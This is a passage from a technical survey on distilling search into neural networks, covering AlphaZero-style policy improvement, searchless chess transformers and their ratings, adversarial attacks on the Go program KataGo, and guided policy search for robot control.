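Distillation improves the policy because y maximizes the same objective. The unchanged prior has no penalty, so it scores Σ P(a)·Q(a), its average estimated value. Since y must score at least as high after its penalty is subtracted, its average estimated value cannot be lower than the prior's. Training the network to match y is one step of policy improvement, and the next search computes another step from there.

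In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) define an improvement as a policy that does at least as well from every state and better from at least one, unless the old policy was already optimal. Choosing moves with higher values guarantees an improvement if the values are exact for the current policy. If the values are approximate, the search may favor a move only because the evaluator overrates it. Oren and colleagues therefore give less weight to estimates with larger expected errors. Their method improved overall results in several settings, including a variant of AlphaZero on 9×9 Go and chess.

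Too few simulations can also break the guarantee. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, which the policy plays with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy's average value is 0.2. A search that uses its two simulations on the two most likely moves and plays the better one gets 0. The paper's solution uses random noise to choose which moves to examine, so that the search sometimes includes less likely moves. It also builds the training target from estimated values instead of visit counts, and gives unvisited moves the policy's average value.

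Grill and colleagues measured how much the training target matters in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, using MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game. With 5 simulations per step, using the exact policy instead of visit counts gave much higher scores, and most of the gain came from using it as the training target. With about 24 or more simulations, the two versions performed similarly. For distillation, visit counts summarize a search well only when the search is long.

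### Other experts for the loop

The exact policy can be computed from a position's values and prior alone, and Frankston and Howard used this fact to build a faster, recursive search called RMCTS. It uses one simulation to get the network's policy and value for a position, divides the remaining simulations among the moves in proportion to that policy, and repeats the process in each resulting position. It then works back from the end of each line, computing the exact policy at every position and using it to average the values of the resulting positions.

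In their small example, going left ends the game with a score of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. If that second choice were made uniformly at random, going right would score −0.5 on average and look worse than going left. The recursive search first finds that 2 is the better second choice, then values the right move at about 1.98 and gives it a probability of 98.4%.

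RMCTS is fast because it can send all positions at the same depth to the graphics processor together. With 1,024 simulations from one Othello position, it took 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 for the usual search. But it fixes the number of simulations for each move in advance, so it can't shift effort toward a line that turns out well. With 256 simulations each, it lost to the usual search by an average of 4 discs over 64 games. With 512 simulations to the usual search's 256, it won by 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time. The speed advantage is smaller in training, where the usual search can also process many games at once, but Frankston and Howard's RMCTS-trained networks still reached the same quality as those trained with the usual search in about a third of the time.

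Expert iteration can also work without a search tree. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) gives the program a temporary copy of its policy network for each game. The program simulates possible continuations with the copy, uses a value network to evaluate the positions they reach, and adjusts the copy to make successful continuations more likely. The method needs no visit counts for later positions, which could help in problems where a search rarely reaches the same position twice. Across six Hex networks, it was about 65 Elo stronger than a search with a fixed simulation policy and about 20 Elo weaker than tree search. These differences grew when each method served as the expert during training, because every round built on the last. An agent trained with policy gradient search still beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273 on a 9×9 board.

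Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, went further and removed both the policy network and the search from training. They trained only a value network, setting each position's target to the best value available one move ahead. The program plays by evaluating every legal move and choosing the best. On a scale from −1 for losing every game to +1 for winning every game, it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in 7×7 Hex against their AlphaZero with 512 simulations. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. But it remained weaker than an AlphaZero-style program that searched in Othello and 9×9 Go. Tree search is thus not always necessary for learning good values, though it can still help a program use them.

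### The evaluator during training

All these methods keep an evaluator throughout training. In the first Hex experiments, the evaluator was the win condition, which the program applied at the end of each rollout. AlphaGo Zero's simulations usually stop long before the end of the game, so its search relies mainly on the value head. AlphaGo Zero still scores every finished self-play game by the rules and trains the value head on those scores.

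Whether a search evaluates positions with rollouts or a value head affects how easily people can change its objective. For example, they could reverse the rules of Hex so that the player who connects the two sides loses. A search with rollouts would use the new objective as soon as someone reversed the scoring, although an old policy network would still direct its first simulations toward the wrong moves. A search that relies on a value head would need that head retrained first.

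The evaluator is still a separate part that engineers can replace. Boige and colleagues put their value network into the search of an AlphaZero-style program for Othello and Go, leaving its policy network and number of simulations unchanged. The program became stronger in both games without retraining. The new value network estimated the same objective more accurately, so the experiment did not test a change of objective.

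Training by expert iteration therefore leaves the evaluator in the system. Developers remove it if they deploy the policy head alone and let it choose each move directly. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network this way and found it far weaker than the full program.

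## Chess and Go without search

Researchers can measure how much of a search's playing strength a network retains by comparing the network's Elo ratings with and without search. A 400-point lead in Elo corresponds to an expected score of 91%, counting a draw as half a win. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network alone played its most probable move. The first AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated slightly higher than the network alone, at 3,144.

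AlphaGo Zero's designers wanted a network that would guide a search. Chess offers a more direct test of distillation because researchers have trained chess networks specifically to play without search.

### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues published their Stockfish labels as a dataset called ChessBench. Its 10 million games yielded 15.3 billion action-values, one for each legal move in each position. An action-value is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move. Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted a score c into a win percentage with

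win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·c)).

An advantage of one pawn becomes a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the correct bin. The networks had 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. Memorization can't explain their results, since only 14.7% of the test positions appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game.

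Ruoss and colleagues compared three prediction targets:

- **Action-values.** The network receives a position and a move, and predicts the win percentage. The program runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.
- **State-values.** The network receives only a position. The program makes each legal move in turn, evaluates the resulting position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
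- **Behavioral cloning.** The network receives a position and gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. The program plays the most probable legal one.

The three large networks predict action-values. Ruoss and colleagues entered them in a tournament with other programs, with 400 games per pair. The table shows the largest network and its main competitors.

| System | Most probable move | Highest predicted value | With search |
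|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | – | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Stockfish 16, as used for labeling | – | – | 2711 (50 ms per legal move) |
| Stockfish 16, normal use | – | – | 2935 (1.5 s per position) |

The largest network is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. Stockfish was also playing below its usual strength, because labeling every move meant spending 50 milliseconds on each one, including obviously bad ones. Its rating rose by 224 points when it could divide about the same total time freely among the moves.

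The gap looks much smaller on chess puzzles. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for the network's teacher. But a puzzle takes only a few moves, while one mistake can lose a long game. Strong players who reviewed the network's games found that most of its losses to other programs were each due to a single tactical blunder.

Giving up search also saved only about half the time per move. On one AI chip, the 270-million-parameter network took 57 milliseconds per move, while Leela with 400 simulations took 116 and was rated 559 points higher. A larger network might narrow the rating gap, but increasing the size from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points.

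### The rating of 2895

The same network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, an online chess site. Stockfish, as used for labeling, has a Lichess rating of 2713, but it earned that rating almost entirely against other bots. The closer comparison is therefore the network's own rating against bots, which was 2299.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the almost 600-point difference. Humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be calibrated to each other. Humans also tend to resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and bots may punish its tactical errors more reliably. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, add that online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in games with long thinking times. They avoid the word "grandmaster"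 for this reason.

The program also used search in some winning positions. In an overwhelmingly winning position, many moves fall into the highest bin, and the network sometimes chose among them aimlessly until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the program play Stockfish's choice whenever the network's predictions for its five best moves were all above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations agreed.

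### Predicting values and predicting moves

These "searchless" students differ in whether they evaluate moves. With an action-value network, the program generates the legal moves, scores each one with the network and picks the best. It keeps most of the structure of a planner but no longer looks several moves ahead. The behavioral-cloning network instead outputs move probabilities, which do not measure how good each move is.

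The network built by Ruoss and colleagues still evaluates moves, but it takes only the current board as input, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. They had the program check for this and set the value of such a move to 50% before choosing. The program would then prefer another move when winning and take the draw when losing. A cloned policy has no move values to adjust, so engineers could forbid the repetition but would need another way to decide when a draw was welcome.

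As with other learned value estimates, using this evaluator for a new objective would require new labels. It can't even be used to prefer faster wins, because every forced checkmate had the same label, 100%, whether it took three moves or five.

Value prediction also produced stronger players than behavioral cloning. Among 9-million-parameter networks trained on 1 million games, the action-value network rated 492 Elo above the cloned one, and the state-value network rated 257 above it. The action-value network had about 30 times as many training examples as the others, because each position gave it one for every legal move. When each network trained on 40 million examples, the action-value network led the cloned one by 252 Elo and the state-value network led it by 264.

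The researchers suspect that training the cloned network on a full distribution over moves, instead of the best move alone, would close most of the gap. Leela and AlphaZero offer some support. Their policies learned from visit counts and trail the same programs' value predictions by 126 and 215 points, respectively. Both gaps are smaller than the cloned network's 250 points, but the programs also differ in many other ways.

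Unlike the action-value network, the cloned network learned to choose legal moves. When the researchers stopped filtering out illegal moves, the cloned network's first choice was legal in 99.5% of test positions, compared with 0.5% for the action-value network. The action-value network had never seen an illegal move in training, so its scores for them were meaningless. It depends on a separate program to list the legal moves.

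### Attempts to close the gap

Treating value prediction as classification improved accuracy. Small networks that predicted which bin the value falls in matched Stockfish's best move in 61.8% of positions, compared with 58.9% for those that predicted a single number with squared error. The best version of the loss spreads each label over neighboring bins, so it penalizes a near miss less than a large error. This raised puzzle accuracy to 82.0%, from 80.6% with ordinary classification.

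A better network design helped more. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) introduced Chessformer, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns how squares relate to each other. A bishop can move between opposite corners, for example, even though they are far apart. The largest Chessformer network learned from Leela's self-play games and reached a rating of 2347 by playing its most probable move, or 2385 by choosing the move that led to the position with the highest value.

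In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a network in which the relations between squares change with the position. Their 191-million-parameter version reached a rating of 2374 using its policy and 2466 using its values, on a scale where Ruoss and colleagues' largest network is fixed at 2299. Using the policy takes about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move that Ruoss and colleagues' network needs. The type of network that generated the training games made almost no difference to the student network, which suggests that the strength of the search matters more.

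The rating of 2466 is the highest on this scale among the search-free results from 2025 and 2026 discussed here. It roughly equals AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 simulations, although the two ratings come from different tournaments. It is still 245 points below the Stockfish setup used for labeling and 392 below Leela with 400 simulations. Better networks also improve programs that search. The new network made the full Leela engine more than 100 Elo stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, on a separate scale for chess engines.

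Comparing ratings from different tournaments requires care. *CHSM8* (2026) rated Ruoss and colleagues' three networks against Stockfish at 2403 for the smallest, 2584 for the middle one and 2505 for the largest. The smallest network's rating was almost 380 points higher than in the original tournament, and the middle network ranked above the largest, reversing their original order.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the 2374-rated policy by training it for play without search. The policy's original training had two drawbacks for this purpose. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move, and the games came from a stronger, searching player, which creates the mismatch that DAgger addresses. Instead of asking the teacher for new labels, Miłosz and colleagues let the network play itself without search and rewarded good results. They added the penalty

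β·KL(π_base ‖ π),

where π_base is the original policy, π is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the original policy first, the penalty discourages the new one from abandoning moves that the original favored.

The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original policy. Some of this gain may be luck, since this version was the best of many. The original policy found 99.9% of checkmates in one move but only 58% of forced mates in five. Training raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%.

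Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version only on puzzles. It solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but was 258 Elo weaker in actual play. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much of a search the distilled network retains.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, used a larger network and then added search back. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model, trained only on game records written as text, can list the legal moves with their values in one call. Without search it scored 2923, compared with 2926 on the same scale for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network. It was no stronger despite having ten times as many parameters, but unlike that network, it didn't need a separate program to list legal moves or finish won games.

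Schultz and colleagues use the term external planning for a tree search that uses the model to predict positions and evaluate moves. This search raised the rating to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. For internal planning, they trained the model on search trees written as text, so that it writes a small tree of its own before choosing a move. It played better when it wrote larger trees. Both methods use more computation for each move.

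### Unfamiliar positions and changed rules

Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, tests how well a distilled network handles unfamiliar positions. Against bots on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network was rated 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960.

The evidence on how well their largest network plays Chess960 is mixed. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes it as dropping closer to amateur level. But in Schultz and colleagues' tournaments it stayed ahead of Stockfish at skill level 10, though its lead shrank from 145 points in ordinary chess to 67 in Chess960. Schultz and colleagues' own model, which had trained on Chess960, was equal to this network in ordinary chess and 70 points stronger in Chess960.

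Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár ran a more controlled test in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They trained a 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench by behavioral cloning, after removing every position with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, or with two bishops of one side on same-colored squares. Such positions can arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They then tested the network on these and other unfamiliar positions, without filtering out illegal moves.

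| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

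The network's ability to follow the rules carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its ability to choose good moves. Low agreement with Stockfish does not always mean bad play, because several moves may be equally good. The network's move was among Stockfish's top three 52% of the time in Chess960 starting positions, but only 3.7% of the time on the artificial boards, so it had almost no useful strategy there.

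Complete games showed a similar decline. In a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished 214 points above skill level 1 in ordinary chess but 24 points below it in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were nearly the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorized openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as usual.

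Horde changes both the starting position and the objective. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black must capture every white piece instead of giving checkmate. The network finished last, behind five weakened versions of an engine that knows the Horde rules. It won 31 of 250 games as White and, according to the published win counts, about 45 of 250 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 for Black, which matches the total for both colors. Some of the old policy still helped because capturing pieces is also useful in ordinary chess, but the network's input could not represent the new goal.

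These tests used a cloned network that was a modest player to begin with, so they don't show how well a strong network that predicts values would adapt.

### Adversarial opponents in Go

A program that is strong on average can also have weaknesses that an opponent could learn to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this with KataGo, a leading Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They estimated that its network plays about as well without search as one of Europe's top 100 players. They trained attackers through many games against a fixed copy of KataGo.

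The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search. It got the network to pass early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack.

The second attacker was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo and learned a different method. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Even amateurs could beat this attacker at Go.

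More search made KataGo harder to beat this way, but only gradually. The attacker won all 1,000 games against the network without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play far better than any human. The attacker's win rate fell to 82% at 1 million simulations and 72% at 10 million, where a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of these two settings, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but the decline from 97.3% is clear.

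Search probably helps so little because it relies on the same network to evaluate positions. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring. A deeper search can find the capture if it looks far enough ahead, but a search that stops earlier still depends on the network's mistaken evaluation.

KataGo's developers later added examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a version using 32 simulations but won about 6% of games against a version using a single simulation. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations and 17.5% with 100,000, although the second figure comes from only 40 games.

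Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested stronger defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A new attacker still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that used 65,536 simulations per move. They also alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. With at least 16 simulations per move, KataGo usually beat the attacker it had just trained against, but with very few simulations it remained vulnerable. The last attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the defended program, still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations.

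## Guided policy search

A chess network receives the same board as the engine it copies, but a robot's network often receives less information than its teacher, such as a camera image instead of the exact position of every object. The teacher is usually a trajectory optimizer, which computes the sequence of controls with the lowest total cost from a given starting state. Mordatch and Todorov (2014) note in *Combining the benefits of function approximation and trajectory optimization* that this takes minutes to hours of processor time without a good first guess. That makes distillation attractive, but simply copying the optimizer's solutions often works badly.

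Guided policy search, which Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2013, changes the teacher, a trajectory optimizer, as well as the student network. In most versions, the optimizer's objective includes a penalty for actions that the network is unlikely to choose. The optimizer then produces trajectories that perform the task well and that the network can imitate.

### Why cloning optimal trajectories fails

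A trajectory optimizer solves for each starting state separately, and its solutions to similar problems can differ sharply. For example, if a robot has to drive around a post, the optimal path may pass it on the left when the robot starts slightly left of center and on the right when it starts slightly right of center. A network trained on both paths with squared error may output roughly their average, which steers the robot into the post. Small networks are especially prone to this because they can't switch abruptly from one solution to the other.

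The optimizer may also use information that the network lacks. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates this with a two-door game. Opening the correct door earns 1 point and opening the wrong one earns nothing. Listening deducts 0.1 points and reveals which door is correct. The teacher is given the correct door, so it opens that door without listening. A student that clones the teacher never learns to listen. It picks a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, although listening first would earn 0.9.

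Cloning can fail even when the player has no way to gather information. In another version of the game, the player can't listen, and the left door pays 2 when it is correct while the right door pays 1. The cloned student still opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn 1. The teacher's actions show which door was correct each time but not how much it paid.

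DAgger doesn't solve this problem, because a teacher that already knows the answer never labels any state with "listen".

### The constrained problem

Guided policy search starts from an optimization problem with two unknowns, a distribution over trajectories p and a policy π with parameters θ:

minimize E_p[ℓ(τ)] over p and θ, subject to p(u|x) = π(u|x) for every state x, control u and time step.

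Here τ is a trajectory and ℓ(τ) is its total cost. If the constraint holds exactly, the solution is the policy with the lowest expected cost. Splitting the problem in two is useful because p can take a form that is much easier to optimize than a neural network. It usually consists of several local controllers, one for each starting state, of the form

u = K_t·x + k_t + noise.

The numbers K_t and k_t change at every time step. To find them, the optimizer approximates the robot's motion as linear and the cost as quadratic around the current trajectory. It solves this simpler problem exactly, as with the cart earlier, and repeats the process around the new trajectory. Each controller works only near its own trajectory, while the network has to work near all of them.

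*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) solves the constrained problem by repeating three steps:

1. Optimize each local controller to minimize E_p[ℓ(x,u) − λ·u] + ν·KL(p ‖ π), with the policy held fixed.
2. Train the policy by supervised learning to minimize ν·KL(π ‖ p) + E_π[λ·u] on the states that the controllers visited.
3. Update the multipliers: λ ← λ + αν·(E_π[u] − E_p[u]).

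The weight ν sets the penalty for disagreement, and α is a step size. The multiplier λ accumulates any remaining disagreement. If the policy's average control is larger than the controller's, λ rises, and the next round pushes the controller toward larger controls and the policy toward smaller ones.

A one-step steering problem shows what the multipliers add. Two equally likely situations produce the same sensor reading, so the policy must steer by the same amount in both. Steering by u has a cost of 4(u − 1)² in one situation and (u + 1)² in the other. A teacher that can tell the situations apart steers by 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Cloning the teacher with squared error gives the average, 0, at an expected cost of 2.5. The best single output is 0.6, with an expected cost of 1.6.

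In this example, the three steps start from a policy output of 0, with ν = 2 and α = 1. If all the distributions have unit variance, the penalty is the squared difference between the controller's output and the policy's. In the first round, the controllers move to 0.8 and −0.5, and the policy moves to their average, 0.15. The policy reaches 0.30, 0.41 and 0.49 in the next three rounds and converges to 0.6. Without the multipliers, it would stop at 0.23, because a fixed penalty leaves each controller partway toward its own optimum.

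In practice, the supervised step also weights each error according to the curvature of the remaining cost. This addresses Amos's objection that squared error penalizes harmless and disastrous mistakes alike. In the steering problem, the right weights would produce 0.6 in a single fit. But in longer tasks, the curvature describes the cost only near the current trajectory, and the policy can't learn an action that the controllers never take, such as listening, however the errors are weighted.

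The penalty weight ν needs careful tuning. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, it starts at 0.01 and doubles at time steps where the controllers and the policy differ more than average. Raising it too quickly forces the two to match before the controllers have found a low-cost trajectory.

### How the teacher became adaptive

Levine and Koltun's original method combined trajectories from the optimizer with the policy's own, without adapting the teacher. It used importance weights, which count each trajectory according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. A good trajectory that the network was very unlikely to produce therefore had almost no influence on training.

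In a second paper from the same year, *Variational Policy Search via Trajectory Optimization*, Levine and Koltun removed the weights. They added −log π(u|x) to the optimizer's cost, which penalizes controls that are improbable under the policy, and trained the network directly on the resulting trajectories. They compared the two methods on a simulated swimmer and a two-legged walker, using networks with 63 to 246 parameters. The original method solved the swimming task immediately because the network could reproduce the optimizer's trajectory. With five hidden units, the original method never learned to walk, but the new one did after the optimizer had modified the trajectory to suit the small network.

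DAgger performed poorly in the same tests. Its early policies reached states far from the optimized trajectory, where the teacher's labels were large and highly suboptimal controls. The teacher was a local controller, though, and a planner that computed a new trajectory from each state would probably have given better labels.

Mordatch and Todorov treated the trajectories and the network's weights as one optimization problem. Their method alternates between the two, as in the three steps above, but measures disagreement by squared distance, so the optimizer needs no derivatives of the policy. They also trained the network to match the teacher's feedback gains, which describe how the best control changes when the state changes slightly. The training set contained 100 trajectories of 100 time steps. The table gives the average cost over 1,000 test trials, so lower is better.

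| Task | Cloning controls | Cloning controls and gains | Adaptive teacher, with gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 0.0119 | 0.00192 | 0.00167 |
| Swimmer | 1.03 | 0.114 | 0.0743 |
| Reaching arm | 0.0195 | 0.00903 | 0.00702 |
| Planar walker | 0.0992 | 0.00754 | 0.00524 |

Most of the improvement came from the gains. Adapting the teacher reduced the remaining cost by another 13% to 35%, but took four to five times as long to compute. Plain cloning with gains already worked well, and Mordatch and Todorov concluded that they needed harder tasks. Their students also received the full state, so the tests did not cover the problem of missing information, where an adaptive teacher should help most.

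### Learning without a model of the robot

All these methods needed a known model of the robot's motion. Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, learned the models from trials instead. The robot runs its current controllers, and the algorithm fits a separate linear model to the motion observed at each time step. It then uses these models to improve the controllers.

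The models are accurate only near the trials that produced them. An unrestricted optimizer could choose a trajectory far outside that region and fail badly, so Levine and Abbeel limited each update by requiring

KL(new trajectories ‖ old trajectories) ≤ ε.

Pooling data from neighboring time steps and earlier rounds reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of four to eight, so each controller needed five trials per round.

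In one simulated task, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole. The local controllers knew the hole's position, but the network received only joint angles and velocities. After training on four hole positions, the network found those holes and four new ones by sliding the peg along the surface. Imitation can therefore produce a search strategy that only the network needs, provided that the teacher adapts.

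*Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (Levine, Wagener and Abbeel, 2015) applied the trajectory optimizer to a real robot, the two-armed PR2. The robot learned to stack toy bricks, put rings on a peg and screw caps onto bottles without demonstrations. Training each controller took about 20 to 25 trials and ten minutes in total. But a controller trained for one brick position succeeded in only three of five attempts when the brick was 2 centimeters from that position.

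### From camera images to motor commands

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* used these controllers to teach a network that could handle different positions. The network had about 92,000 parameters. Twenty times a second, it received a camera image and the state of the robot's arm, and it produced commands for the arm's seven joints. The cost for each task was

0.001·d² + log(d² + α) + 0.01·‖u‖²,

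where d measures how far the gripper is from its target position, α here is a small constant, and u contains the motor commands. The first term pulls the gripper in from a distance, the second rewards precise placement, and the third penalizes effort. Screwing on a bottle cap required an extra term for turning the wrist.

During training, the robot usually held the target object in its left hand, which gave the teacher the object's exact position, while the student had to locate it from the image. The researchers first trained the vision layers to locate objects, using about 1,000 images, and trained the local controllers to basic competence. The full alternation then needed only two to four rounds. Training took three to four hours per task, including about 15 minutes of robot movement.

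| Task | Training trials | Success, training positions | Success, new positions | Success, visual distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 156 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a block into a shape-sorting cube | 171 | 96.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 240 | 91.1% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 288 | 88.9% | 83.3% | 62.5% |

Each percentage comes from 12 to 60 attempts, with only 12 for bottles in new positions. The policies often failed when the background changed drastically or when another object covered the target.

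The success rate at new positions fell to between 58% and 88% when the researchers kept the vision features from the object-locating stage instead of training the whole network together. A more conventional design, which estimated the object's position and passed it to the control layers, never got the block into the cube. Its estimates were off by about a centimeter, and many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimeters. These comparisons test ways of training the vision layers, so they don't show how much the adaptive teacher contributed.

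### Mirror descent and error bounds

The earlier convergence results guarantee a good policy only once the controllers and the network agree. They don't cover a run that stops after two to four rounds, as on the PR2. Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, simplified the method and studied how the policy changes from round to round. Their version has two steps:

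1. Find controllers p that minimize the true cost, subject to KL(p ‖ π) ≤ ε.
2. Train the policy to minimize KL(p ‖ π).

The limit ε replaces both the penalty and the multipliers. The method is an exact form of mirror descent, an established optimization algorithm, if the robot's dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, and the supervised step is a convex problem. Under these conditions, the policy improves in every round.

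Neural networks do not meet these conditions, so the supervised step may lose some of the controllers' improvement. Montgomery and Levine bound this error by a quantity that depends on the step size. A simple argument shows why a small step helps. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The old policy is within ε of the new controllers, so the best-fitting new policy must be at least as close. The expected costs of the controllers and the new policy can then differ by at most

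T·√(ε/2).

For 100 steps and ε = 0.02, the difference is at most 10 out of a possible 100. A smaller ε reduces the possible loss but also limits how much the controllers can improve in one round. On simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the simpler method matched or outperformed earlier versions and had fewer settings to tune.

### Teachers with privileged information

Privileged information is information that only the teacher receives. It is especially useful for flying robots, because a partly trained network could destroy the vehicle. In *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015) trained a simulated quadrotor to avoid obstacles. The teacher used model predictive control (MPC), replanning at every step from the vehicle's exact position, orientation and velocities. The student did not receive the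 position and set the four rotor speeds using 30 laser distance readings and the vehicle's orientation and velocities.

The MPC teacher flew every training flight and was penalized for departing from the network's choices. Replanning protected the vehicle when the teacher's model was wrong. When two rotors ran 8% off their expected speed, controllers that had been planned entirely in advance crashed 46 times in 360 flights around a cylinder and 76 times in 120 flights down a hallway. The MPC teacher never crashed in either setting.

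The final networks flew without a teacher through random forests and winding hallways. With the rotor error, the network trained by the full MPC method flew for an average of 96 seconds in the forest, compared with 60 for the one trained on controllers planned in advance. In the hallway, however, the network trained by a simpler MPC variant flew for 51 seconds, compared with 29 for the full method, so safer training did not always produce a better network.

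Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, separated flying from labeling. At each step, the planner that flies the vehicle minimizes

J + λ·KL(planner ‖ policy),

where J is the expected future cost and λ is now a fixed weight. The penalty steers the vehicle toward states that the student would visit. A second run of the planner, without the penalty, supplies the training label for each state. PLATO therefore collects data much as DAgger does, but the student never controls the vehicle during training. In simulated flights with laser or camera input, PLATO crashed much less often in training than DAgger and often produced a better final policy.

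PLATO's labels still come from a planner with full information. Although the method can correct a mismatch between the states that teacher and student visit, it can't correct a teacher that relies on facts hidden from the student. In the two-door game, PLATO's labels would never include listening.

### Teacher and student after 2017

Guided policy search needs few trials on a real robot, but it requires the full state during training, and most versions have to return the robot repeatedly to the same starting positions. After 2017, robotics researchers turned increasingly to reinforcement learning in simulators, which can run many trials quickly and always provide the full state. This weakened the case for using trajectory optimizers as teachers.

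The teacher-student arrangement survives in a common approach that trains a teacher by reinforcement learning with privileged information from the simulator, then trains a student to imitate it using only the sensors on the real robot. Li and colleagues, who devised the door games, cite walking robots and robotic hands as areas where extra information in training has helped. Many of these teachers finish training before the student starts, which brings back the original problem with cloning.

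The paper's own method, Guided Policy Optimization, trains the teacher and student policies together. The teacher improves by reinforcement learning, the student imitates it, and the algorithm then moves the teacher's policy back toward the student's. Under idealized conditions, each round amounts to a mirror descent step on the student's objective. In both door games, the student found the best strategy by imitation alone.

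Li and colleagues also tested methods on simulated robots, giving the student noisy readings and no joint velocities. Methods with a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the tasks, and their performance fell quickly as the noise increased. The best versions of Guided Policy Optimization generally did better than all the alternatives, but these versions also trained the student on the reward. The version that used imitation alone generally did worse than direct reinforcement learning with a fully informed value network. Adapting the teacher makes imitation more effective, but the student may still need to be trained on the reward.

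The method can also fail if the teacher gets too far ahead of the student. In a difficult memory game, the student's network could not retain the information that the teacher used, and when the limit on their disagreement was loose, training never closed the gap between them.

Plain cloning is still used where the student has all the information it needs. *GCImOpt* (2026) trains small networks on optimal trajectories with ordinary squared error, without adapting the teacher. The networks receive both the robot's state and its goal.

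### Where the cost function goes

In guided policy search, the cost function is written explicitly, and the optimizer computes the controllers. Zhang and colleagues summed penalties for errors in speed, height, orientation and rotation, for departing from the rotor speeds used in hovering, and for flying too close to an obstacle. An engineer can read the safety distance and each penalty's weight in the function.

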